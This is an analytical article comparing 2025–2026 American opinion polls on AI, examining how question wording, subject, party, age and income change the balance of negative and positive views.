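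Judging by YouGov's list, many of those who chose Pew's middle answer were probably not very excited. In June, 37% of adults told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, but only 16% of YouGov's respondents ticked "excited", with or without "concerned". The list probably misses some mild excitement, because people tend to tick only the few words that fit best, under three each in this poll.

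Pew's two questions also differ in time frame. Among 2026 poll questions with a middle answer such as "equally", "equal amounts" or "mixed", those about the future drew more positive answers than those about the present. The positive share was 9% for Gallup's question about what AI does, 9% for Pew's about how AI's growing use makes people feel, and 10% for the Ipsos question about AI's impact on society today. For the three questions about the future, it was 16% in Pew's February survey, 16% in YouGov's early March poll and 18% in Annenberg's summer survey. Some Americans apparently expect benefits that they don't see yet.

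The time frame may explain less than the 2026 polls suggest, because older polls fit that explanation less well. In early 2023, Monmouth asked what AI would do to society, and only 9% gave a positive answer. In August 2025, YouGov asked whether the benefits of AI for society outweighed the drawbacks, and 25% said they did, although respondents could also answer "about equal".

### Trends that disagree

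Three of the five pollsters asked their question in both 2025 and 2026, at about the same time of year. The table gives estimated margins of error for the change in net score.

| Survey | 2025 net score | 2026 net score | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June to June | −40 | −43 | −3 | ±3 |
| Gallup, May to May | −19 | −30 | −11 | ±5 |
| Quinnipiac, April to March | −6 | −21 | −15 | ±8 |

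Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion became clearly more negative, and the difference between their figures could easily be chance. Pew found little or no change, and its figure differs from both of theirs by more than sampling error would readily explain.

Pew's shift was smaller than Gallup's and Quinnipiac's even as a share of the people who could still become negative. In 2025, half of Pew's respondents were not yet more concerned than excited, and over the next year a net 2 points moved to the concerned side, or 4% of that half. In Gallup's surveys, 8 of a possible 69 points moved to the negative side, or 12%. In Quinnipiac's, 11 of a possible 56 did, or 20%.

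Gallup and Pew may have found different trends because they asked different questions. People who were already uneasy about AI in 2025, but thought its good and harm balanced out, could have decided by 2026 that the harm was greater. They would then change their answer to Gallup but not to Pew. Changes in the order and introduction of the questions may also have contributed.

The trend also depends on which starting year a writer chooses. In Gallup (2026), the trend since 2023 is as flat as Pew's, but views have worsened sharply since 2024 or 2025.

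Roser mentions only one trend, the rise in Pew's ratio since 2021. Yearly figures from Pew Research Center (2026) show that most of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Gallup's published series begins in May 2023, and Quinnipiac's in 2025. The evidence for the largest known change in American opinion of AI therefore comes from a single pollster's question. The change was far too large to be due to chance, but none of the other four surveys can confirm its size.

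Opinion seems to have settled since the spring of 2026. Neither Quinnipiac nor Annenberg found a clear change when it repeated its question later in the year. Shortly before that, the positive share in YouGov's series on society rose from 26% in January (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026) to 31% at the start of April. Each poll had about 1,100 people, so a 5-point rise is only a little more than chance would produce.

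### General polls that Roser left out

A different choice of surveys might have given a different result. The next table lists other polls that asked about AI in general and published both negative and positive shares.

| Poll | Middle answer | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Ratio | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026: impact on society | Equally | 40 | 16 | 2.5 | −24 |
| NBC News, February–March 2026: feelings toward AI | Neutral | 46 | 26 | 1.8 | −20 |
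| NBC News, February–March 2026: costs and benefits | None reported | 57 | 34 | 1.7 | −23 |
| YouGov, early March 2026: effects on society | Equally | 47 | 16 | 2.9 | −31 |
| YouGov, March–April 2026: effects on society | Neither | 46 | 31 | 1.5 | −15 |
| YouGov, May 2026: pessimistic or optimistic | None reported | 51 | 25 | 2.0 | −26 |
| YouGov, August 2025: benefits and drawbacks | About equal | 36 | 25 | 1.4 | −11 |
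| Napolitan, December 2025: good or bad for America | None reported | 40 | 41 | 1.0 | +1 |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all six results from 2026, so Roser's choice of polls did not create that lead. His selection did include the two most lopsided questions, Pew's, with a ratio of 5.8, and Gallup's, with 4.3. The 2026 ratios in this table are all well below both, as is the 3.5 from Ipsos's question about society today. A chart of the omitted polls would have suggested a ratio of about two to one.

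Pew's February survey would have met all of Roser's conditions. It had 5,119 respondents, more than any of the five surveys in the chart, and Pew published the results in June. If Roser had used it instead of Pew's June survey, the top bar would have shown 40% negative and 16% positive, but there would have been no trend back to 2021.

### NBC's two questions

For NBC News (2026), two polling firms interviewed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. They reached 620 by mobile phone and another 309 through an online survey sent by text message. The sample is closer to Roser's standard than a panel of volunteers, although it leaves out adults who are not registered to vote. The margin of error of ±3.1 points is the figure for a simple random sample of 1,000, so it doesn't account for weighting.

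The pollsters gave voters a list that included AI along with public figures, parties, places and institutions, in random order, and asked how positive or negative they felt about each. AI's net score of −20 was between those of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (−18) and the Democratic Party (−22). Only Iran, with which the United States had just gone to war, scored much lower.

Some of that may reflect a sour mood among voters, or the other names on the list. All but two of the 14, Pope Leo and the comedian Stephen Colbert, had negative scores. But fewer voters felt very negative about AI than about any politician on the list, and far fewer felt very positive. Donald Trump scored −12, with 29% of voters very positive about him and 47% very negative. For AI, 5% were very positive, 22% very negative and 27% neutral. Those figures also fit Roser's point that strong feelings about AI are mostly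 negative.

NBC News also asked voters whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. According to The Washington Times (2026), 34% said they do and 57% said the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, which leaves about 9% who chose neither. On the first question, 28% were neutral or unsure.

Because both results come from the same survey, they also suggest how people in the middle would divide. The positive share was 8 points higher on the second question, and the negative share was 11 points higher. If nobody switched sides, about 42% of the people who were neutral on the first question but took a side on the second chose the positive side, well below the 60% in the comparisons with Ipsos. Of everyone who took a side, 36% were positive on the first question and 37% on the second, so the overall balance barely changed.

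Both estimates may be roughly right, because they describe different people. Someone who sees a lot of good and a lot of harm in AI would probably choose "equally" if it were an option, but might not call themselves neutral. This would also explain why YouGov got so many more positive answers when it offered "neither" than when it offered "equally". But NBC's two questions differ in subject as well as in answer options, since a person can dislike AI and still think its benefits outweigh its harms.

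### The speed of AI development

In an October 2026 survey of AP-NORC's probability-based panel, 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). This is one of the most consistent results in polling on AI. In February, Pew found that 63% thought AI was developing too fast, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure.

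Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said AI was moving too fast was 71% in YouGov's early May poll, 74% at the end of the month and 71% in July. In Pew's February survey it was 75%. YouGov's published figures fell from 71% in early May (YouGov, 2026) to 65% at the end of the month (YouGov, 2026) and 63% in July. But the three answers in the early May poll add up to 100%, with no room for people who didn't know, while 12% said they didn't know at the end of the month.

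A majority of Americans can think AI is moving too fast without a majority opposing it. In Pew's February survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 40% expected it to have a negative impact on society, so at least 23% of adults held the first view without the second. The share who answer "too slowly" isn't a fair count of AI's supporters either, because a person can be pleased with AI without wanting it to go faster. Answers about speed show that Americans are uneasy, but not whether more of them are negative than positive about AI.

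### Opt-in polls

Roser left out YouGov's polls because their respondents come from a panel of volunteers. YouGov does draw a random sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and selects panel members to be representative of adult citizens (YouGov, 2026). It then weights the results by age, education, past votes and other characteristics.

On general questions about AI, relying on volunteers appears to make only a modest difference. Pew's February survey and YouGov's early March poll both asked about AI's future effects on society and offered an "equally" answer. The positive share was 16% in each. The negative share was 40% in Pew's survey and 47% in YouGov's, and the "equally" share was 31% in Pew's and 27% in YouGov's. Pew specified a 20-year period and YouGov did not, which could explain part of the 7-point difference in negative answers. The positive share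 differed much more between YouGov's two polls than between YouGov's early March poll and Pew's survey, so for adults as a whole, wording seems to matter more than how the pollster found respondents.

In May, YouGov asked people whether they were pessimistic or optimistic about AI's effects on society. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 51% were pessimistic and 25% optimistic.

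Napolitan's polls of registered voters, which RMG Research carried out, are the clearest exception to the negative pattern. The net score for "AI programs like ChatGPT" fell from +20 in July 2025 to +1 in December. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and was as precise as a simple random sample, the margin of error on the change is about ±8 points, so the 19-point fall was probably real.

The mention of ChatGPT may have made answers more favorable to AI in both polls, but it doesn't easily explain the fall between them. The fall fits with what Gallup and Quinnipiac found between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and suggests that much of the change took place in the second half of 2025. It also makes the July result a poor guide to opinion 16 months later, when Roser's article appeared.

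Other polls from 2025 were negative, some only mildly. In a University of Chicago poll, about two in five Americans expected AI to hurt society more than help it, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. In YouGov's August poll, the drawbacks led the benefits by 11 points.

The surveys agreed less in the summer of 2025. Pew's net score was already −40 and Gallup's was −19, but Quinnipiac's was −6, only just outside its margin of error, and Napolitan's was clearly positive. The agreement that surprised Roser in November 2026 arose partly because opinion had worsened so much on the questions where AI had been doing best.

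## How the answer changes with the subject: medicine, jobs, privacy and one's own life

Most Americans expect AI to do good in at least one area, medical research. In early 2026, 57% thought its effect there over the next ten years would be positive, and only 16% thought it would be negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas in all, offering the same answers as in its question about the country.

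| Area | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Net score | Survey in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57 | 16 | +41 | February–March |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24 | 31 | −7 | February–March |
| Education and skill development | 29 | 40 | −11 | June–July |
| The economy | 19 | 38 | −19 | February–March |
| The creative arts | 22 | 43 | −21 | February–March |
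| Household utility costs | 14 | 38 | −24 | February–March |
| Mental health and well-being | 17 | 48 | −31 | February–March |
| Environmental protection | 15 | 48 | −33 | June–July |
| US competition with China | 5 | 43 | −38 | February–March |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 12 | 51 | −39 | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 12 | 58 | −46 | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 11 | 61 | −50 | June–July |
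| Personal privacy and data security | 6 | 69 | −63 | June–July |

Annenberg warns against ranking the results together because they come from two surveys. Its question about the country got nearly the same answers in both surveys, so timing is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between medicine and jobs. But the order of topics with similar results, such as mental health and the environment, means little. The figure for utility costs may also be out of date. Annenberg asked about them before opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, and in a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 72% of opponents of local data centers cited electricity costs as a reason.

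The average of the 13 net scores is −26, almost the same as the −25 for the country as a whole in the spring. The similarity is partly luck, because the average depends on which areas Annenberg chose. Adding more kinds of scientific research to the list would probably have raised the average, and adding more kinds of online crime would probably have lowered it.

Many Americans who expect AI to help medical research don't expect it to help the country. In the spring survey, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research and 17% expected one on the country, so at least 40% expected the first but not the second.

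### Fox News's six areas

In April 2026, Fox News's pollsters similarly asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI "mostly helps, mostly hurts or doesn't make much difference" in each of six areas (Fox News, 2026). They drew the voters at random from a national voter file and interviewed three-quarters of them by telephone and the rest online.

| Area | Helps (%) | Hurts (%) | Not much difference (%) | Net score |
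|---|---|---|---|---|
| US competitiveness with other countries | 38 | 32 | 29 | +6 |
| Your life | 26 | 30 | 43 | −4 |
| People's daily lives | 33 | 38 | 28 | −5 |
| The nation's economy | 27 | 42 | 30 | −15 |
| Job creation in the United States | 21 | 56 | 21 | −35 |
| People's privacy | 13 | 63 | 23 | −50 |

Voters and Annenberg's respondents broadly agree about privacy, jobs and the economy, even though Fox News asked what AI does now and Annenberg asked about the next ten years. They seem to disagree about competition with other countries, probably because of the wording. Annenberg asked about AI's "impact" on "U.S. competition with China", which could mean that the United States pulls ahead or that the rivalry gets worse. More of its respondents were unsure about China (30%) than about any other area. Fox's question is clearer, but positive answers led by 6 points, barely more than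 the margin of error of about ±5 points, which doesn't account for weighting.

In the same survey, 43% of voters had a favorable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavorable one, according to *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026). Balara attributes the unfavorable opinions to the harm people see in these areas. That is plausible, but it explains the favorable opinions less well, because at least 17% of voters had a favorable opinion of AI without thinking that it mostly helps them.

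### Medical research and health care

In April 2025, 59% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more good than harm "when it comes to medical advances", and 24% expected more harm. When the poll asked about "health care" instead in March 2026, adults were about evenly split, with 43% expecting more good and 45% more harm.

The net scores of +35 and −2 were recorded less than a year apart, but the two questions are about different things, and Quinnipiac doesn't present the results as a trend. An "advance" is an improvement by definition, so the phrase suggests a good outcome before anyone has thought about AI. Health care also includes insurance decisions, bills and the chance to see a doctor. Using AI for some of this was already unpopular in April 2025, when 71% said they would be uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims.

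Quinnipiac asked two other questions, about day-to-day life and education, in identical words both times, and the net score fell by 15 points on each. If views of medicine worsened by the same amount, the change in wording accounts for the other 22 points of the 37-point fall. This estimate is rough, because Quinnipiac didn't ask about medical advances again and so there is no way to check the assumption.

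Annenberg's spring survey is better evidence that hope for medical research held up. It took place at about the same time as the March poll, yet its positive share of 57% is close to the 59% that Quinnipiac found a year earlier for medical advances. Annenberg also offered a middle answer, which usually lowers the positive share.

Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% would want to rely on both, 14% only on a human and 3% only on AI. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill sees this as a sign of the lack of trust in AI. But people were asked to suppose only that the tool was more accurate than a human working alone, so a patient could trust it and still think that a doctor might catch some of its mistakes.

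### Education

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 64% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 32% to 27%. Education had the most negative result of the three areas in the poll.

Annenberg's result for education was much milder, at 40% negative, 29% positive and 25% in the middle. On other questions, people in the middle seemed to lean positive when a pollster made them choose. On education, the poll without a middle answer had a slightly smaller positive share than Annenberg's and a negative share 24 points larger.

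One possible reason is that Annenberg asked about "education and skill-development", which may remind adults of things they could learn with AI's help. "Education" on its own probably makes people think of schools, and many Americans worry about AI's effect on children. In April 2025, 54% told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were very concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, and another 29% were somewhat concerned. Whatever the reason, the people in the middle evidently don't lean positive on every subject.

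### Police, banks and employers

Questions about particular uses of AI can also get positive answers. In April 2025, 53% of adults said they would be comfortable with AI helping the police identify suspects, for example through facial recognition, and 42% said they would not. Only 30% were comfortable with companies using it to screen job applications, and 27% with banks using it to screen loan applications.

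Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people may see police use as protecting society, while the other uses affect their own jobs and loans. The wording of Quinnipiac's question may also have helped. AI would "assist" the police but "screen" the applications, and people may find it easier to accept an assistant than a machine that could reject them.

A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that adults were evenly split on whether the military should use AI in surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in support and 44% opposed. But they opposed its use to select military targets by 51% to 36%. Someone can accept a particular use without thinking that AI does more good than harm, so these answers are not directly comparable with those in Roser's chart.

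### AI for society and for oneself

Three polls from 2026 asked about AI's effect both on other people and on the respondent.

| Poll | Others: positive (%) | Others: negative (%) | Oneself: positive (%) | Oneself: negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, October: good or bad | 42 | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Pew, February: next 20 years | 16 | 40 | 23 | 31 |
| Fox News, April: helps or hurts | 33 | 38 | 26 | 30 |

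Ipsos and Pew asked about society, and Fox asked about "people's daily lives".

In Ipsos's survey, adults who called AI bad for society outnumbered those who called it good by 15 percentage points, but the two sides were tied when asked about AI's effect on them personally. Based on the figures in ABC News, at least 8% of adults called AI good for them personally but didn't call it good for society. Strong opinions were still mostly negative, with 15% saying AI was extremely bad for them and 3% saying it was extremely good.

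In Pew Research Center's survey, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 24 percentage points for society and by 8 for people themselves. The 8-point gap is still too large to be due to chance. More people were unsure about their own future (19%) than about society's (13%).

The Fox poll shows a different pattern. Far more voters said that AI made little difference to their own lives (43%) than to people's lives in general (28%), but those who did see a difference were equally likely to say it was for the better (46% in both cases).

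When Fox asked an earlier version of the question in January 2026, more voters said AI had so far mostly helped them (26%) than mostly harmed them (20%), while 53% saw little difference (Fox News (2026)). In April, 26% still said it helped, but the negative share had risen to 30%. Voters may have become more negative, but Fox had also dropped "so far" from the question and changed "harmed" to "hurts". Many voters in April had also just answered questions about jobs or privacy, because Fox asked about the six areas in random order.

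### Half of voters or a third of adults

In November 2025, 50% of registered voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, while 37% called it good for society, according to Fox News. The article doesn't give the shares who called it bad, but for daily life that share could be at most 50%. Four months later, only 34% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll gave a positive answer about daily life.

The difference in polling dates explains little of the 16-point gap between the positive shares. Quinnipiac's positive share was already 38% in April 2025, seven months before the Fox poll, and it fell by only 4 points over the year.

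The 16-point gap also has little to do with Fox polling registered voters rather than all adults. Graduates are more likely than other people to vote, and in the November poll they were 12 points more likely than other voters to call AI good in daily life (Balara). But even if graduates made up 10 percentage points more of Fox's sample than of the adult population, they would raise the overall share calling AI good by only about 1 point. Registered voters may also differ from other adults in income and age, but these differences would have to be very large to produce a gap of this size.

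That leaves wording as the most likely explanation. Fox asked whether AI is good or bad, while Quinnipiac asked people to weigh the good it will do against the harm. A person who finds a chatbot useful today might easily call AI a good thing but worry about what it will do later. When Fox later let voters say that AI made little difference, only 26% said it helped them. Many of the 50% in November had probably felt little effect from AI and chosen the more favorable of two answers.

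### Why people rate their own lives higher

Americans also rate their own finances more highly than the country's economy. In April 2026, 61% of adults said the country's economic situation was worsening, but 39% said their own was, according to Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus* (2026). In the same month, 40% of voters rated their personal finances as excellent or good, while 26% rated the economy that way.

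In all 16 surveys since August 2021 in Fox News's trend tables that asked about both, more people gave a good rating to their own finances than to the economy, by 12 to 24 points. The gap between people's views of AI's effects on themselves and on society may therefore have little to do with AI. In Ipsos's survey, the share of positive answers differed by only 8 points.

The pattern has at least two possible explanations. People know their own lives from experience but learn about the rest of the country mainly from the news, which tends to report what goes wrong. People also tend to think misfortune is more likely to happen to others, which psychologists call optimism bias. These surveys can't show how much either contributes to views of AI.

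But people can also be right to give different answers. If AI saved most people an hour a week and helped criminals steal the savings of a few, most people could truthfully say it was good for them and bad for society. Parents might say the same if they like using a chatbot at work but worry about their children's schooling. The gap therefore doesn't show that Americans have been misled about AI's effect on society, or that they would come to like AI if they used it more.

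### Fewer jobs, but not one's own

Large majorities expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The next table combines results from the other pollsters with Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) and a March Fox News poll.

| Poll, 2026 | Question | Fewer jobs or a negative effect (%) | More jobs or a positive effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Number of US jobs over 20 years | 71 | 5 |
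| Quinnipiac, March | Number of job opportunities | 70 | 7 |
| Fox News, March | Jobs eliminated or created in five years | 59 | 7 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on employment and jobs over ten years | 58 | 12 |
| Fox News, April | Effect on job creation | 56 | 21 |

Americans' answers about jobs are more consistently lopsided across surveys than their answers on any other subject. The negative share varies, partly because the surveys offer different answer choices. When Fox asked in November 2025 whether AI would eliminate or create more jobs, for example, 31% said it was too soon to tell. Pessimism has also grown. Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs was 7 points higher than in 2024, and Quinnipiac's figure rose by 14 points in a year.

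Workers are far less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. In a Fox News poll that month, 31% of employed voters were concerned and 69% were not.

Annenberg's 29% is a share of all adults, including the 30% who were not working, so it isn't directly comparable to the other two results, though it is similar in size. About 41% of those with a job were worried. Annenberg asked about losing a job or having hours reduced, which can happen long before a job becomes obsolete, so it makes sense that more workers were worried.

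In 2025, Triantoro used the term "Workforce Paradox" for the contrast between people's fears for the country and their confidence in their own jobs. A year later, she said that people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine being hurt by it themselves. The figures support this. In March, just over 70% of both white-collar and blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, so at least 40% of workers expected this without being concerned about their own job.

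People can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without worrying about their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine out of ten workers would keep theirs. Employers can also cut jobs by hiring fewer people, which hurts those looking for work more than those who already have it. And some workers may think AI threatens other people's occupations. Blue-collar workers were as pessimistic about job opportunities as white-collar workers, but only 22% were concerned about their own job, compared with 32% of white-collar workers. Both samples are small, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

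Confidence also depends on how far ahead people look. In Fox's November 2025 poll, 51% of employed voters said AI was good for their current job and 39% said it was bad. For their long-term career goals, 43% said good and 48% said bad. Concern about one's own job rose in Quinnipiac's polls from 21% of workers in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, a change with a margin of error of about ±5 points, but Fox found no increase between November and March.

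### "No matter how you ask"

The title of Roser's article fits the general questions in the chart but is too broad if it refers to every question about AI. Positive answers clearly outnumber negative ones on medical research, and did so in late 2025 when employed voters were asked about their current jobs. Positive and negative answers are about even on health care and on whether AI is good for people personally. Changing the subject can affect the result more than changing the wording. The net score ranges from −43 to −15 across the five surveys in the chart, which ask about AI as a whole in different ways, and from −63 to +41 across Annenberg's 13 areas.

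Even a general question can get a positive result. In April 2026, Echelon Insights found that 45% of adults saw AI as more of an opportunity and 38% as more of a threat, with 17% unsure. The wording probably helped, because people who are merely uneasy may hesitate to use a word as strong as "threat", while even a sceptic can grant that AI is an opportunity. Pew's pairing of "concerned" with "excited" probably has the opposite effect.

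## Differences by party, age, income and use of AI

Roser writes that concern about AI "is not confined to one party". In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned. Results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the Quinnipiac University Poll also lean negative in both parties.

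| Survey, 2026 | Republicans: negative (%) | Republicans: positive (%) | Democrats: negative (%) | Democrats: positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 49 | About 10 | 56 | About 10 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 36 | 22 | 41 | 15 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 52 | 39 | 59 | 32 |

Ipsos's October survey is an exception, with 51% of Republicans calling AI good for society and 47% calling it bad. That 4-point gap is a statistical tie, since its margin of error would be about ±6 points even if 1,000 of the 2,545 respondents were Republicans. Roser's headline would therefore not be true of Republicans alone on this question, but the statement about concern still holds, since nearly half called AI bad.

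Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they are concerned about AI than in whether they are concerned. In Quinnipiac's poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans in an opt-in poll from September called the risks of AI very serious.

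Majorities of both parties often agree on what to do about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Over four months, opposition to local data centers rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. ScienceBlog quotes Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that "concern about AI is bipartisan" and that either party could gain by convincing the public it has the right approach.

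Results for groups are less certain than results for the whole country. A group a quarter the size of the full sample has twice the margin of error. Annenberg's national margin is ±3.5 points, but assuming the same design effect, it is about ±5.6 for the survey's 515 Republicans and ±10 for its 157 independents. The independents' net score fell from −23 in the spring to −35 in the summer, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size.

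### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The table combines that figure with those in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) and Roser's for 2026. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

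| Pew survey | Republicans more concerned (%) | Democrats more concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 46 | 31 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 |

Pew's national figure has hardly changed since 2023 because a 10-point rise in concern among Democrats offset a 10-point fall among Republicans. Democrats are now probably the more concerned party. The gap is 7 points, with a margin of error of about ±4 points if each party made up about half of the 2026 sample. Pew reported the reversal in the title of the September 2026 article that Roser cites, along with Democrats' greater worry about AI's effect on jobs. In March, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they expected fewer job opportunities.

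The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious explanation for the shift. The Washington Times (2026) links the shift to the new administration's support for AI, deregulation and new infrastructure, and to its reversal of earlier federal oversight. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows how confidence changed over the same period.

| Little or no confidence in... | Republicans, 2024 (%) | Republicans, 2026 (%) | Democrats, 2024 (%) | Democrats, 2026 (%) |
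|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

The first row could reflect politics more than AI, because people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and only 36% trusted the United States, while 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. Democrats had evidently not lost faith in regulation itself. The second row is harder to explain this way, because the election did not change who ran the companies, yet the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12.

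Most of the evidence is still about timing. In Pew's surveys, Republican concern fell by 9 points between August 2023 and June 2025, so part of the fall may have come before the election. Some people may also have changed party and kept their opinion of AI. The administration's support for AI has not made Republicans steadily warmer toward it. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026.

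The Washington Times also cites an Axios Harris poll in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The Democratic figure is surprising next to Pew's. Both can be right if even more Democrats became more negative, but people are poor at remembering their past opinions.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison concluded from an October 2025 survey that AI was "not a polarized issue". This was consistent with Pew's survey a few months earlier, in which the parties were tied. The 2026 figures fit that conclusion less well, though the 7-point gap between the parties is still small by the standards of American politics.

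### Young adults

People under 30 used to be the least worried about AI but have become one of the most worried groups. Pew's figures, from McClain and Park, are the shares of people who are more concerned than excited about AI, while Gallup's are the shares who think it does more harm than good.

| Year | Pew, under 30 (%) | Pew, 65 and over (%) | Gallup, under 30 (%) | Gallup, all adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
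| 2021 | 31 | 43 | – | – |
| 2022 | 29 | 45 | – | – |
| 2023 | 42 | 61 | 30 | 40 |
| 2024 | 39 | 59 | 27 | 31 |
| 2025 | 47 | 56 | 36 | 31 |
| 2026 | 55 | 59 | 47 | 39 |

Pew's and Gallup's surveys differ on the recent national trend, but both show adults under 30 becoming more negative about AI. Since 2024, the share of under-30s with a negative view has risen by 16 points in Pew's surveys and 20 in Gallup's. Pew's total barely moved because concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47% over the same two years. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.8 points for all adults. For a group a fifth of that size, the margin would be about ±4 points, so the rise among the young is too large to be due to chance.

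The under-30s of 2026 are partly different people from the under-30s of 2021, since five of the twelve birth years are new. Could the newcomers alone explain the rise from 31% to 55%? If everyone who was in the group both times had stayed at 31%, and each birth year were equally large, the concerned share of the newcomers would have to be

(55 − 31 × 7/12)/(5/12) ≈ 89%.

That is hard to believe, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

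Whether older people are as negative as the young depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 59% of people over 65 were concerned, at least as high a share as among the young. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that older people were the least likely to expect AI to harm society in Pew's February survey, at 35%, compared with 48% of under-30s. Annenberg's summer figures for the effect on the country are similar, at 30% and 47%. Older people were also far more often unsure in February (21%, compared with 8% of the young). People who are unsure what AI will do may well be concerned about it, and Pew's June question did not offer "not sure" as an answer.

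In Ipsos's survey, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, 8 points more than among all adults. But Quinnipiac's March poll found almost no difference between Gen Z and baby boomers in views of AI's effect on daily life. Among Gen Z, whom Quinnipiac defines as people born between 1997 and 2008, 55% expected more harm than good and 36% more good than harm. For baby boomers the figures were 58% and 33%. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference. If a fifth of it was Gen Z, the margin of error on the gap between that group's two figures was about ±14 points.

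Fear about jobs is probably part of the reason under-30s became more concerned about AI. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points in a year in Gallup's survey and by 12 points in two years in Pew's. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people aged 50 to 64 are just as likely to expect fewer jobs, and they became less concerned about AI overall.

Annenberg's questions about particular areas suggest another reason. The widest age gap in negative answers was over the environment, where 67% of under-30s and 35% of people over 65 expected a negative effect. Young adults were also more negative about education, the arts and household utility costs. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that they have even become more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health. Young adults were still more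 positive than negative about medical research, but by a smaller margin than other people. Among under-30s, 43% expected a positive effect and 25% a negative one, compared with 63% and 9% of those over 65.

### Men, women and income

In Quinnipiac's poll, men and women differed twice as much as Republicans and Democrats did about AI's effect on their daily lives. Among men, 42% expected more good and 49% more harm, a net score of −7. Among women, the figures were 26% and 61%, a net score of −35. The gap between men and women was 28 points, compared with 14 points between Republicans and Democrats.

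Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) describes the same pattern. In February, 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 36% of men and 43% of women expected a negative one. For their own lives, 29% of men and 17% of women expected a positive effect, while 27% of men and 33% of women expected a negative one.

Differences in income are larger still. The last column of the table covers only people with a job.

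| Household income | More good in daily life (%) | More harm (%) | Use AI in their job (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26 | 60 | 11 |
| $50,000–100,000 | 38 | 55 | 27 |
| $100,000–200,000 | 37 | 55 | 41 |
| Over $200,000 | 52 | 41 | 62 |

The richest households were the only income group in Quinnipiac's poll that leaned positive about AI, but the group is small. If it made up a tenth of the sample, the margin of error on its 11-point lead was about ±20 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The gap between the richest and poorest households is much less likely to be due to chance. The share expecting more good than harm was 26 points higher among the richest, twice the share among the poorest.

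People with high incomes may have more to gain from AI. They are more likely to have office jobs where it can save them time, and perhaps to own shares in companies that profit from it. White-collar workers were more positive than blue-collar workers (43% compared with 32%), and graduates were more positive than other adults (40% compared with 31%). In YouGov's May poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. These characteristics overlap, and the published results don't show how much each matters with the others held constant.

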